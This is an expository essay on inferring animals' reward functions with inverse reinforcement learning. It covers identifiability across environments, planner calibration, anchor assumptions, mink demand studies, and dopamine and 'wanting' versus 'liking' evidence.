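In a single environment, the behaviour of a noisily rational animal leaves one number per state undetermined. That number is $v(s)$, how good the state is for the animal, and anyone who knew it for every state could calculate the reward function. Cao and colleagues proved that a second environment can supply these numbers. The animal has the same reward function in both places, so the two formulas for its reward must agree. With the amount of noise set to 1, this gives an equation for every state and action:

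$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)} = \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') - \tilde\beta \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde v(s') - v(s) + \tilde v(s)$$

Symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. The observer knows the left side from the animal's behaviour, and the only unknowns on the right are $v$ and $\tilde v$. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions in each, there are 20 equations and 20 unknowns, and the observer can solve them with ordinary algebra unless some equations follow from the others.

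In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the animal's behaviour, so the observer can at best recover the reward function up to a constant. For example, a jay that values bread at 1 and a worm at 3 behaves like one that values them at −9 and −7, provided every other reward is also 10 lower. The observer can learn how much more the jay values the worm than the bread, but not whether the jay finds either one good.

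The environments also have to differ in the right way. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the method fails if one can shape the reward differently in each environment and end up with the same shaped reward in both. For example, lengthening the wait from four steps to six doesn't separate the jay that wants a worm worth 3 from its double, which wants only the last step of the wait, worth 2.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is now worth about 1.59 to both, because the worm still always follows the last step. An environment in which the wait sometimes ends without a worm does separate them.

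Small measurement errors cause large errors in the estimated reward if the worm is only rarely missing in the second environment. A worm worth $w$ adds $0.9w$ to the value of the last step if it always comes, and $0.81w$ if it comes nine times in ten. An error of 0.1 in the measured gap between these values shifts the estimate of $w$ by about 1.1. If the worm never comes in the second environment, the same error shifts the estimate by only about 0.11.

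Later work extends the theorem in ways that would help an experimenter. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers three environments, and also two agents that share an environment but have different discount factors. An experimenter can't set a jay's discount factor, so animal studies have to change the environment instead. Early results required the observer to know each policy exactly, but *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relaxes this requirement. It shows that records from two sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that carries over to any other. With records from a single environment, it guarantees this only for small changes to that environment.

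Choosing the environments well saves time, which matters when an animal needs many sessions to learn each task. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), if an observer could build any environment, the number needed would grow only logarithmically with the number of states. Real experimenters have a limited set of cages. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available environments to estimate the reward reliably, then select environments to reduce the remaining uncertainty, which greatly reduced the number of demonstrations they needed.

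Cao and colleagues' proof assumes that the animal knows how each environment works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how well an observer who can't see an agent's beliefs can predict what it will do in a new environment. Their agent always does what is best according to its own model of the world, and that model correctly predicts the effects of its actions wherever people have watched it. Its behaviour there still only partly determines what it will do elsewhere, even when the observer knows what it is trying to achieve. In their example, a medical program has learned what each treatment does, but nobody can tell which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed, because two models of the disease fit everything the program has seen and recommend opposite treatments for those patients. Similarly,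 a jay's first choices in a new aviary reflect what it expects as well as what it wants. The experimenter can give it time to learn how the aviary works, but then has to judge when it has learned enough.

### Ruling out planners one at a time

If an observer assumes that jays choose *worse* actions more often, by the same formula with the sign reversed, Cao and colleagues' equations will still give a unique answer, but one in which the jay hates worms. Both accounts fit the jay's behaviour perfectly in two environments, and testing it in more would not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores its reward also fits, since it can reproduce whatever the jay does in each environment. Two environments can therefore determine the jay's reward only if the observer has already assumed a planner.

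More environments can show that a particular planner is wrong, though. In the world with 10 states and 2 actions, the jay's policies in two environments contain 20 free numbers. Its reward function has 19, leaving aside the constant, so a noisily rational jay's policies must satisfy one extra condition. With three environments there are 30 free numbers and 11 conditions, and a jay that plans in some other way is unlikely to meet them all by chance. If no reward function fits, at least one assumption is false. The false assumption could be about the planner, the discount factor, what the jay knows about the environments, or whether its wants stayed the same.

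Suppose the jay that chooses between bread now and a worm later values the bread at 1 and the worm at 3, and waits for up to four steps but no longer. The experimenter then replaces the worm with a portion worth 6. A bird that loses 0.5 for each step of waiting will wait up to ten steps, because $6 - 0.5n$ is at least 1 until $n$ exceeds 10. A bird that can look only four steps ahead will still give up after four, because a larger portion is no easier for it to foresee.

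| Account of the jay | Longest wait for 3 | Longest wait for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.5 for each step of waiting | 4 | 10 |
| Discount factor of 0.76 | 4 | 6 |
| Foresight of 4 steps | 4 | 4 |
| Foresight that grows with the stakes | 4 | 10 |

If the bird waits ten steps, the experimenter can reject fixed foresight and steady discounting. But a bird that doesn't mind waiting would do the same if it looked four steps ahead for a small prize and ten for a large one. This kind of planning is plausible, since an animal that finds planning an effort should plan further when more is at stake. The difference matters to a keeper considering making the bird wait 12 steps for the large portion. A bird that dislikes waiting would get a net reward of 0, having given up bread worth 1, while a bird that doesn't mind waiting would gain 5.

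Another test could distinguish these two birds. The experimenter takes the bread away and offers the same worm after either two steps or four. A bird that dislikes waiting should choose the shorter wait, while a bird with limited foresight should be indifferent. But if the bird chooses the shorter wait, one can still say that it has limited foresight and settles ties in favour of whatever comes first. Each new test forces the defender of such an account to add another assumption. At some point most biologists would rightly dismiss the account, but the jay's behaviour doesn't determine when they should.

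The test also depends on the assumption that doubling the food doubles its value to the jay, which may not be true. If value grows with the square root of the amount, two worms are worth about 4.2 rather than 6. A jay that loses 0.5 a step would then wait six steps, exactly as if it discounted the future.

### Learning the planner where the goal is known

Another approach, called *calibration*, begins with a task where the animal's goal is almost certain. A mouse that has gone without water wants water, so if it takes a wrong turn on the way to a drink, the error is probably in its planning. The researcher can use such tasks to learn how the mouse plans, then apply that model of its planning to tasks where its goal is unknown.

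For example, suppose a thirsty mouse takes the correct turn 95 per cent of the time when water is one junction away, but only 60 per cent of the time when it is six junctions away. If a wrong turn is worth nothing to the mouse, noisy rationality implies that distance has reduced the water's influence on its choice to about a seventh. The researcher then puts nesting material six junctions away, and the mouse again takes the correct turn 60 per cent of the time. After calibration for distance, the mouse seems to want nesting material about as much as water. Without calibration, someone who compared this 60 per cent with the 95 per cent for nearby water would conclude that the mouse cares little about nesting material.

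Economists use known goals in a similar way. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants only to win the game, and uses this to infer the server's beliefs about the chances of winning with each direction of serve. It is safer to assume a single goal for a tennis player than for a mouse. If the mouse wanders off at distant junctions because it is curious, the researcher will mistake its curiosity for careless planning. The researcher will then allow too much for carelessness when studying the nesting material, and overestimate how much the mouse wants it.

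Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested calibration on simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some agents planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a short way ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a noisy version, for a total of 12. For each kind, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. They scored each inferred reward by the true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

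They also tried a method that used no known rewards. It started from a planner trained to be optimal, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the agents' behaviour.

| How the researchers obtained the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned it on grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
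| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, with no starting point | 2.6% |

Both ways of learning the planner worked better than assuming one, provided the researchers started from known rewards or an assumption of competence. Without either, the method recovered almost nothing of value, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Yet it predicted behaviour well. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, this version predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 62.0 per cent for the version trained on known rewards. An account of an animal can therefore predict its behaviour in new environments better than rival accounts do and still be useless as a guide to what the animal wants.

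Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged by their results, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When they gave the method an exact model of a perfect planner and applied it to agents that planned perfectly, it scored 98.1 per cent, against 86.9 per cent for the learned network. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias. But an exact model can do very badly when it is the wrong one for the agent, and the same model scored 8.7 per cent on noisily rational agents.

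*Supervised Reward Inference* avoids much of that loss by not modelling the planner. It trains a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, using examples where both are known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum score for every kind of agent. In a simulated robot task, it inferred where an object should go from gestures that reached towards the place without moving the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards.

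The method requires the behaviour it interprets to come from the same source as the behaviour it learned from. In the robot tasks, it also went wrong where the examples didn't cover everything the robot might do, sometimes inferring rewards with false peaks that a robot could exploit. The method used thousands of examples for the grids, but no one could set a mouse thousands of tasks with different known goals, because experimenters can reliably create only thirst, hunger and a few other needs. Even a large collection of examples would leave out the goals people most want to know about, such as a hen's possible desire to bathe in dust for its own sake.

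### Fixing one reward in every state

Instead of testing in more environments, economists often assume that they already know the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor* action. In the world with 10 states and 2 actions, this supplies 10 of the 20 rewards, and the policy's 10 free numbers determine the rest if the planner, discount factor and transitions are known. A natural anchor is an action such as doing nothing, with its reward set to zero.

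Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor fits the behaviour perfectly but gives the wrong rewards. For example, a jay might live in a cage with a sunny perch and a draughty one. Sitting in the sun gives it a reward of 1 per step, while sitting in the draught or hopping between the perches gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. An observer who assumes that sitting still always has a reward of 0 will infer a reward of 9 for hopping into the sun and −10 for hopping out of it. The jay will then seem to love arriving at the sunny perch but get nothing from sitting there.

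If the keeper has to close off half the cage, the observer will say that it makes no difference which half, because the observer has assumed that sitting is worth 0 on both perches. In fact, a jay shut in the draughty half loses 1 at every step. But if the keeper leaves the whole cage open and makes one perch more attractive by a known amount, the predicted response is the same under the true rewards and the anchored ones. Rawat and Rust cite work that identifies predictions that a wrong anchor doesn't affect.

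An anchor is easiest to defend when the agent can leave. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of people reading serial fiction, in which the researchers set the reward for giving up the series at zero. This is reasonable because someone who stops reading gets nothing more from the series. A zero reward for doing nothing is harder to justify for a caged animal, because an animal that does nothing is still in the cage, and being there may be pleasant or miserable.

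### Letting animals set the price

Animal welfare scientists were comparing environments long before there were theorems about it. The simplest method is a preference test, in which the animal chooses between two places. In the 1970s the Oxford zoologist Marian Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but came to prefer the run after some experience of it. The birds were probably choosing what they knew at first, so an observer who stopped at the first choice would have concluded that hens like battery cages.

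A preference test also doesn't show how much the animal cares. Dawkins and others therefore borrowed the idea of consumer demand from economics and made animals work for what they wanted. The experimenter increases the work required, for example by requiring more lever presses, and records how much the animal still obtains. As *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* explains, animals should keep working for necessities as the work increases but cut back sharply on luxuries. *Elasticity* measures this as the slope of a graph of the amount obtained against the work required, with both on logarithmic scales. If doubling the work reduces an animal's visits from 20 to 18, the elasticity is about −0.15, whereas a drop from 20 to 5 gives an elasticity of −2.

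In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) applied the method to 16 mink. According to their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, each animal lived alone in an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One gave access to a pool 1.5 metres long and 20 centimetres deep. Others held a second nest, a raised platform, toys, a tunnel, or new objects such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink valued space alone. The researchers added weights of up to 1.25 kilograms to the entrance doors, starting from no weight, and kept each setting for seven days.

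The pool came first on all four of their measures. The mink spent the most total effort on it, pushed the heaviest doors to reach it, and reduced their visits to it least as the weight increased. It also had the largest consumer surplus, an economist's estimate of how far the value of something exceeds what the buyer pays. When Mason and colleagues blocked the way to the pool for a day, the stress hormone cortisol in the animals' urine rose by 34 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when they removed the food. Cortisol didn't rise when they blocked the second nest or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues concluded that cages on fur farms frustrate mink, particularly by preventing them from swimming.

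A demand study assumes less about how an animal plans than methods that infer rewards from paths through a labyrinth. If a mink underestimates how heavy a door will be, it presumably makes the same mistake at every door, so the ranking of the compartments stays the same, and the researcher doesn't have to know how large the mistake is. But the ranking is reliable only if the mink knows what is behind each door and any fault in its planning affects all the compartments alike. Poor foresight would affect them differently, because it would reduce the weight a mink will push for something whose benefits come later, such as exercise, but not for an immediate pleasure.

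*Using economic techniques*, a report on four years of work with mink, finds that the four measures agreed well, but that elasticity depended on how much effort a resource took to begin with. If reaching the pool already takes as much effort as opening a 1-kilogram door, raising the door's weight from 0.5 to 1 kilogram increases the total effort by a third, not by 100 per cent. If visits then fall from 20 to 18, the true elasticity is about −0.37, more than twice the figure based on the weights alone.

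Vinke, Hansen and colleagues reviewed the evidence on mink and water in *To swim or not to swim* (2008) and found it inconclusive. In one experiment, 14 of 40 mink with a bath never entered it. In that experiment and another, mink were in or around the water in only 1.4 per cent of observations, though an animal may value something highly and need little of it. When mink had to press a lever for access, their demand for a running wheel was as steady as their demand for water. When the only route to food led through a bath, they were slower to use that route and scratched at the blocked dry one. When doors became heavier, mink visited the water less often but swam more per visit, so a count of visits would understate their demand for swimming.

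Some rival explanations of the weighted-door results have failed. Mink like to drink from a pool, so they might have pushed the doors to get a drink, but they kept working for the pool even when they had a bowl of water they could reach without effort. Hiding the pool from view seemed to make little difference to how much they wanted it, although hiding toys reduced their interest in them. The cortisol result is less secure. A later study that Mason took part in found no significant rise in cortisol when the researchers blocked the pool, and Vinke and colleagues point out that losing access through a familiar door may be stressful whatever is behind it.

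Prior experience is a more serious problem. Mink that have never had a bath don't consistently make more repetitive movements, which often indicate poor welfare, than mink that have one. Vinke and colleagues conclude that the water probably creates the motivation to use it, rather than meeting an innate need. If so, the weighted doors measured a want that the experiment had helped to produce. A farmed mink that has never seen a pool may not miss it, though it might still benefit greatly from having one. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025), a scientific opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, lists the lack of open water among the hazards of current cages and links it to restricted movement and to mink being unable to explore or forage.

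### How far a planner stays the same

Calibration works only if the animal plans the same way in the task where we know its goal and the task where we don't. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption even for people, who probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. The assumption can fail badly even within a single day. The rhesus monkeys looked much more impatient when choosing between drinks than when foraging, so a planner calibrated on their drink choices would have been wrong about their foraging.

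Attention can change the planner even when the task stays the same. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses two sets of demonstrations from a person teaching a robot. The person gives the first set without guidance and the second after the researchers direct their attention to features that the first left unclear. The paper assumes that the person wants the same thing both times but gives each set its own measures of rationality. This works because the researchers know when they redirected the person's attention. An experimenter usually can't see when a mouse's attention wanders, and could explain any change in its behaviour by assuming a new planner.

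Calibration depends on hunger and thirst, but these may change more than what an animal wants. Depriving a mouse of water makes its goal clear, but may also make it hastier or more careful. Researchers can partly test whether thirst does more than make water more valuable. In the labyrinth example, water one junction away had about seven times the pull of water six junctions away. If greater thirst only makes water more valuable, it should strengthen both pulls and leave their ratio unchanged. A different ratio would suggest that the mouse was discounting or looking ahead differently. But if thirst also made the mouse more careful at every junction, the ratio would stay the same, and the researcher would mistake the extra care for extra desire.

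Stress raises a similar difficulty, because the test itself can cause it. In one study that Vinke and colleagues review, mink's stress hormones peaked in the second week after researchers closed off a bath, and then fell. A mink may plan differently in that week than it does a month later, so how hard it works for something at one time may not predict how hard it works at the other.

Comparisons across ages are riskier still, since young animals are learning what their actions do. Researchers who raised ranch mink by hand found that the animals never became proficient swimmers unless they encountered water early. An adult that stays out of the pool may therefore have no interest in swimming, or may swim too badly to enjoy it. Species also differ. In similar tasks, rats took some account of the pause after a reward, while monkeys largely misjudged it. A planner learned from one species can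 help researchers decide what to test in another, but they still need to run the test.

The assumption of a stable planner is easiest to defend for one animal, over a few days, in similar tasks and at the same level of hunger. Researchers can check it by mixing in trials with a known goal. They can also test a calibrated planner on a second known goal before using it to infer an unknown one. For example, a planner learned from thirsty mice looking for water should at least predict how the same mice look for food when they are hungry. If it can't, there is little reason to believe what it implies about nesting material. Success would strengthen the case for using it there but not settle it, because mice may look for food and water in much the same way but build nests quite differently.

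## Evidence from the brain and body

Calibration needs a task in which the animal's goal is almost certain, and there is no such task for most of the wants that people are curious about. An animal's nervous system might provide evidence about these wants that its behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes an observer who knows only the environment and everything the animal would do in it. This observer could not distinguish two jays that behave identically, even if very different things were happening in their brains.

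In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show what such an observer misses. Alice has a full house, which only four tens could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, anyone who read her code could tell which it was. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and nerve cells have no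 names to go by.

### What a recording could add

The jay from the earlier example takes bread worth 1 instead of waiting four steps for a worm worth 3. It may discount the future, dislike waiting, or be unable to look four steps ahead. A researcher who had found nerve cells whose firing tracks the value of the jay's prospects could take the bread away and record those cells while the jay waits for the worm. The table shows the value of the jay's prospects under each explanation.

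| Steps left | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.7 | 0.72 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Dislikes waiting, at 0.75 a step | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Foresight of 3 steps | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The short-sighted jay is easy to pick out, because its firing jumps once and then stays level. The other two are harder to tell apart, because their values both keep rising and differ only in whether the increases get larger. If the cells respond less and less to each extra unit of value, one jay's growing increases could look like the other's equal increases. The researcher therefore needs to know exactly how firing depends on value, not just that firing rises with value.

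A *bridging assumption* is a claim about how a signal relates to an animal's reward. Recordings alone can't establish it, because the proof of Theorem 1 still applies when an observer has recorded every cell in the jay's brain. For any reward function, one can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour and firing, so the data are compatible even with a jay that hates worms. A bridging assumption is therefore another normative assumption, but it is easier to test than many of the others. If the cells fire for water when the bird is thirsty and stop responding once it has drunk its fill, there is some reason to trust them when the bird looks at nesting material.

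### Whether a brain contains a reward function

Some chess programs have one part that scores positions and another that searches through moves, and anyone who reads the code can tell them apart. If a jay's brain is built in a similar way, the split between planner and reward is a fact about how the brain works, and we can reject a compatible pair of planner and reward that matches nothing in the brain, however well it predicts behaviour. The greedy jay, whose only desire is to do each thing it does, would need a brain that stores a score for every action in every situation. The indifferent jay would need a brain in which the value of food plays no part in choosing an action.

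*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment that is evidence against both accounts in rats. The rats learned that when a metal lever slid out of the wall, they would get a mouthful of water three times as salty as the sea, and they shrank away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies lose sodium overnight, a state these animals had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again. Several brain regions that use dopamine, a chemical signal between nerve cells, became highly active. If the rats' brains had only stored how well each action had turned out, the rats would have stayed away. Instead, their brains seem to work out how attractive a lever is when it appears, based on what it predicts and what the body currently lacks.

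The sign-reversed jay, which hates worms but pursues what it hates, is harder to reject because its brain would be identical to that of a jay that likes worms. One researcher can interpret the activity of a group of cells as a worm's value, while another can interpret the same activity as the worm's unpleasantness and add that jays choose the most unpleasant option. Only a bridging assumption about which direction of the signal is good can settle the disagreement.

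Another objection to the claim about mechanism is that a brain may not store reward in any single place. A jay's preference for worms could be our own summary of its hunger, its memories and the strength of thousands of neural connections, with nothing in the bird that combines them. Similarly, a nematode that turns when a smell weakens may contain nothing that corresponds to a reward for smell.

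A brain may also contain more than one candidate for the animal's reward function. Berridge distinguishes a sudden pull that a cue triggers, which depends on dopamine, from a more deliberate desire based on memories of how good something was. The two conflict in the salt experiment, because a rat guided by memory would have avoided the lever until it had tasted the salt again and found it good. There may be no answer to which of these is the rat's reward function. A researcher could still reject an account that matches neither, so evidence about mechanism remains useful for ruling pairs out, but is less useful for choosing one.

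### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is the signal researchers have most often proposed as the brain's reward signal. In tasks with cues and food, however, short bursts of dopamine seem to track the prediction error, which depends on what the animal expected as well as on what it gets. If a jay unexpectedly finds a worm worth 3, for example, its prediction error is 3. If a tone always comes just before the worm, the jay learns that the tone is worth 3, without discounting. The error is then 3 when the tone sounds, because the jay did not expect it, and 0 when the worm arrives. If the worm fails to arrive, the error is −3. A researcher who mistook these bursts for the reward would conclude that the trained jay values the tone but not the worm. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, note that dopamine cells often respond more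 to a learned cue than to the reward it predicts.

Behaviour gives little evidence about whether a signal is the reward or the prediction error. The prediction error has the same form as a reward changed by potential shaping, with the value $V$ in place of the arbitrary potential $h$, so the same policy is best for both the reward and the prediction error. An animal that has finished learning and seeks the largest prediction errors, measured against its settled values, will therefore behave exactly as if it sought the reward.

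### Mice in an empty arena

Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps put movements in order. The study's 14 mice explored a featureless arena in the dark, with no task or reward. A program divided their movements into 37 common "syllables", such as rearing up or turning, which typically lasted about 0.4 seconds.

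Dopamine rose during almost every syllable, often about as much as when a mouse found an unexpected chocolate chip. After an unusually large rise, the mouse used that syllable more over the next few minutes, and its choices were harder to predict for the next few seconds. To test whether the dopamine caused these changes, Markowitz and colleagues used light to release a natural amount of it whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. Some mice began to perform that syllable more often, and still did so in later sessions without the light. The mice that learned best were those whose ordinary behaviour had followed their own dopamine most closely. The light didn't set off movements or make the mice prefer any part of the arena.

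Markowitz and colleagues then simulated a mouse that chose each syllable to get as much dopamine as possible. After training on the recordings, the simulated mouse strung syllables together much as the real mice did. The researchers conclude that mice explore as if to maximise dopamine, which looks like direct evidence of a reward function in the brain.

The experiment with light is strong evidence that dopamine shapes behaviour, but dopamine may still not be the reward. Markowitz and colleagues treated it as a reward in their model, but say their data are also consistent with versions in which it is a prediction error. They say dopamine might instead reflect how unexpected a movement was in its context, or how much what the mouse sensed differed from what it expected to sense, neither of which measures what the mouse wants.

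Teaching an animal to do something is also different from making it want to do it. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) cites the experiment as strong evidence that dopamine is a teaching signal. If dopamine strengthens whatever a mouse has just done, the light may have given the mouse a habit of rearing without any desire to rear. An IRL method that assumed a fixed planner would still infer that the mouse had come to value rearing. A keeper who relied on that inference might build a taller cage to accommodate a habit that the experimenter had trained.

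### A correlation of 0.3

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used data from the same mice to test whether rewards inferred from behaviour alone would resemble dopamine. It analysed 159 sequences, treating the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action, with ten of each. Dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats a transition, so the method infers a mean and a spread of rewards for each transition. In the best version, the mean inferred rewards and mean dopamine had a correlation of about 0.3, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Versions that gave each transition a fixed reward did less well.

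With a correlation of 0.3, a linear fit based on the inferred rewards would account for about 9 per cent of the variation in mean dopamine. This is modest, but the method inferred the rewards without the dopamine recordings, so the order of a mouse's movements contains some information about its dopamine.

The correlation with dopamine is much weaker evidence that the method found what the mice want. Markowitz and colleagues had already shown that mice use a syllable more when it comes with more dopamine. Any reward function that gives high numbers to common choices should therefore correlate somewhat with dopamine, even a trivial one that is just the logarithm of how often the mouse makes each choice. If that trivial reward also reached 0.3, the correlation would show only that dopamine goes with frequent movements.

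The figure also depends on which of the many compatible rewards the method returns. With ten syllables, a researcher who assumes noisy rationality can choose ten potentials freely and use them to shape the rewards to look more or less like dopamine, without changing any prediction about behaviour. Comparing dopamine with the prediction errors that the inferred rewards imply would be more informative. As in the labyrinth, shaping would leave those errors unchanged, because the choice of the next syllable determines the next state.

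The inferred rewards also had a similar spread around their mean to dopamine signals. Part of this resemblance may come from the paper's use of a skewed family of distributions, which it justifies by citing earlier findings of skewed dopamine signals in rodents. The paper claims only to recover a reward compatible with the behaviour under its assumptions, not a unique true reward.

### Wanting and liking

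Most researchers, including Kent Berridge, once thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge changed his mind when experiments contradicted this. His group measured pleasure by squirting a solution into a rat's mouth and watching its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. The advantage of this method, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015), is that the rat doesn't have to approach or choose anything, whereas how much an animal eats or which food it chooses depends on its motivation as well as its pleasure.

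Drugs that block dopamine did not make the rats lick their lips less, which is evidence against the idea that dopamine produces pleasure. Berridge and colleagues then destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. According to Robinson and Berridge, these rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they reacted normally to sugar. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste.

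*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) reviews experiments in which raising dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder, without reliably increasing their liking for it. Liking depends on different chemicals acting in much smaller areas. Injecting opioids or certain related substances into "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre, can double or triple a rat's lip-licking. The same injection just outside a hotspot can make the rat pursue food intensely without liking it more. Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because either could occur without conscious feeling.

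Studies of people provide similar evidence. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as anyone else, even if they are apathetic about getting them. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

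These results raise the question of which process a reward function should describe. Suppose a rat chooses sugar over resting on 73 per cent of trials, and a drug that raises dopamine increases this to 88 per cent. If the noise in its choices stays the same, the inferred gap in value doubles, from about 1 to about 2. Yet the rat licks its lips no more than before. The drug may have changed the reward function, so that the rat now wants sugar twice as much. Or the reward may be the liking, which hasn't changed, and the drug may have altered the planner so that the rat works harder for the same pleasure. Recording the rat's brain doesn't settle which description is right, because both fit the brain activity and the behaviour.

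A reward function measures how much an animal wants something, which can be a bad guide for someone trying to help the animal. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated use of an addictive drug can make the dopamine system overreact to the drug and its cues for months or years, so that wanting grows while liking stays the same or falls. A rat in this condition might push a very heavy door to reach cocaine, and an experimenter who measured its demand would rank the drug above food. With a dopamine-depleted rat, an observer would make the opposite error and infer that sugar is worth nothing to it. A keeper who therefore stopped giving it sugar would take away one of the few things it still liked.

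Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation between wanting and liking "apparent". On this theory, genes specify goals, and the same goal makes an animal work for a reward and produces its emotion when the reward arrives. Evolution then has to specify each goal only once, which makes it plausible that wanting and liking usually agree in a healthy animal in its natural habitat. Berridge's most dramatic evidence comes from rats with damaged, drugged or electrically stimulated brains. But Rolls's evolutionary argument only concerns how brains are likely to have evolved, and experiments on these rats show that an animal can lose pursuit while its reaction to sugar stays intact. An observer can't assume that wanting and liking agree in a laboratory or on a farm, where animals meet foods and drugs that their ancestors never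 did.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that science can't determine whether animals feel anything when they react. Berridge replies that nobody can be certain of another person's feelings either, and that it is a double standard to demand certainty only for animals. This is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility that rats feel pleasure, but even if lip licking were a perfect measure of liking, inferring a pleasant feeling from it would require a further assumption.

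### Signs of stress

Welfare researchers more often measure signs of distress, such as the rise in cortisol in mink that had lost access to a pool. To infer welfare from these signs, they assume that a stronger stress response means things are going worse for the animal.

Stress chemicals in the brain may not reliably indicate distress. Corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) is a chemical messenger that helps start the body's stress response. One theory of addiction holds that CRF produces the distress of withdrawal, which people then take drugs to escape. Robinson and Berridge point out that food also triggers CRF release in part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, when the animal is in no distress. Stimulating CRF signals in some regions makes rats pursue food or drugs more eagerly, and the rats don't try to avoid the stimulation but, if anything, seek it out. Cortisol is similarly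 ambiguous, since it also rises with exercise and mating.

Measures such as cortisol may show how much something matters to an animal without showing whether it is good or bad. If a mink's cortisol reliably rises when the pool is closed but not when an empty compartment is, it is hard to argue that the mink is indifferent to the pool. To conclude that the mink wants the pool, a researcher also has to see which way it pushes the door, and assume that mink generally push towards what they want.

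### How far shared anatomy reaches

People can report what they want and like, so one could establish a bridging assumption in humans and apply it to animals whose brains work in the same way. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) provide some material for this argument, although they reason from other mammals to humans. They wanted to give AI systems a better starting point for learning human values, which they suggested consist of values we share with other mammals, together with human cognition and several thousand years of culture. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, grief and play.

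Starting from the seven systems would make some reward functions for a mouse much more plausible than others. For example, it's more reasonable to assume at first that a mouse cares about its young and avoids danger than that it values turning left. The similarity between dopamine-depleted rats and Parkinson's patients also supports this starting point, because both pursue rewards less but still react to sweetness. But a list of systems doesn't give their weights, such as how much a mouse values play compared with food. It also doesn't show whether a mouse that stops playing has lost interest or is afraid. Sarma and Hay expect observation to refine the starting point, but more observation can't correct it where two accounts predict the same behaviour.

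Similar circuits can also do different things. Berridge reports that in one part of the rat's brain, both intense "wanting" and intense "fear" require dopamine, and that a change in the surroundings can switch many sites from producing one to producing the other. Even in the species we know most about, researchers can't assume from a rise in dopamine that the animal is drawn to something.

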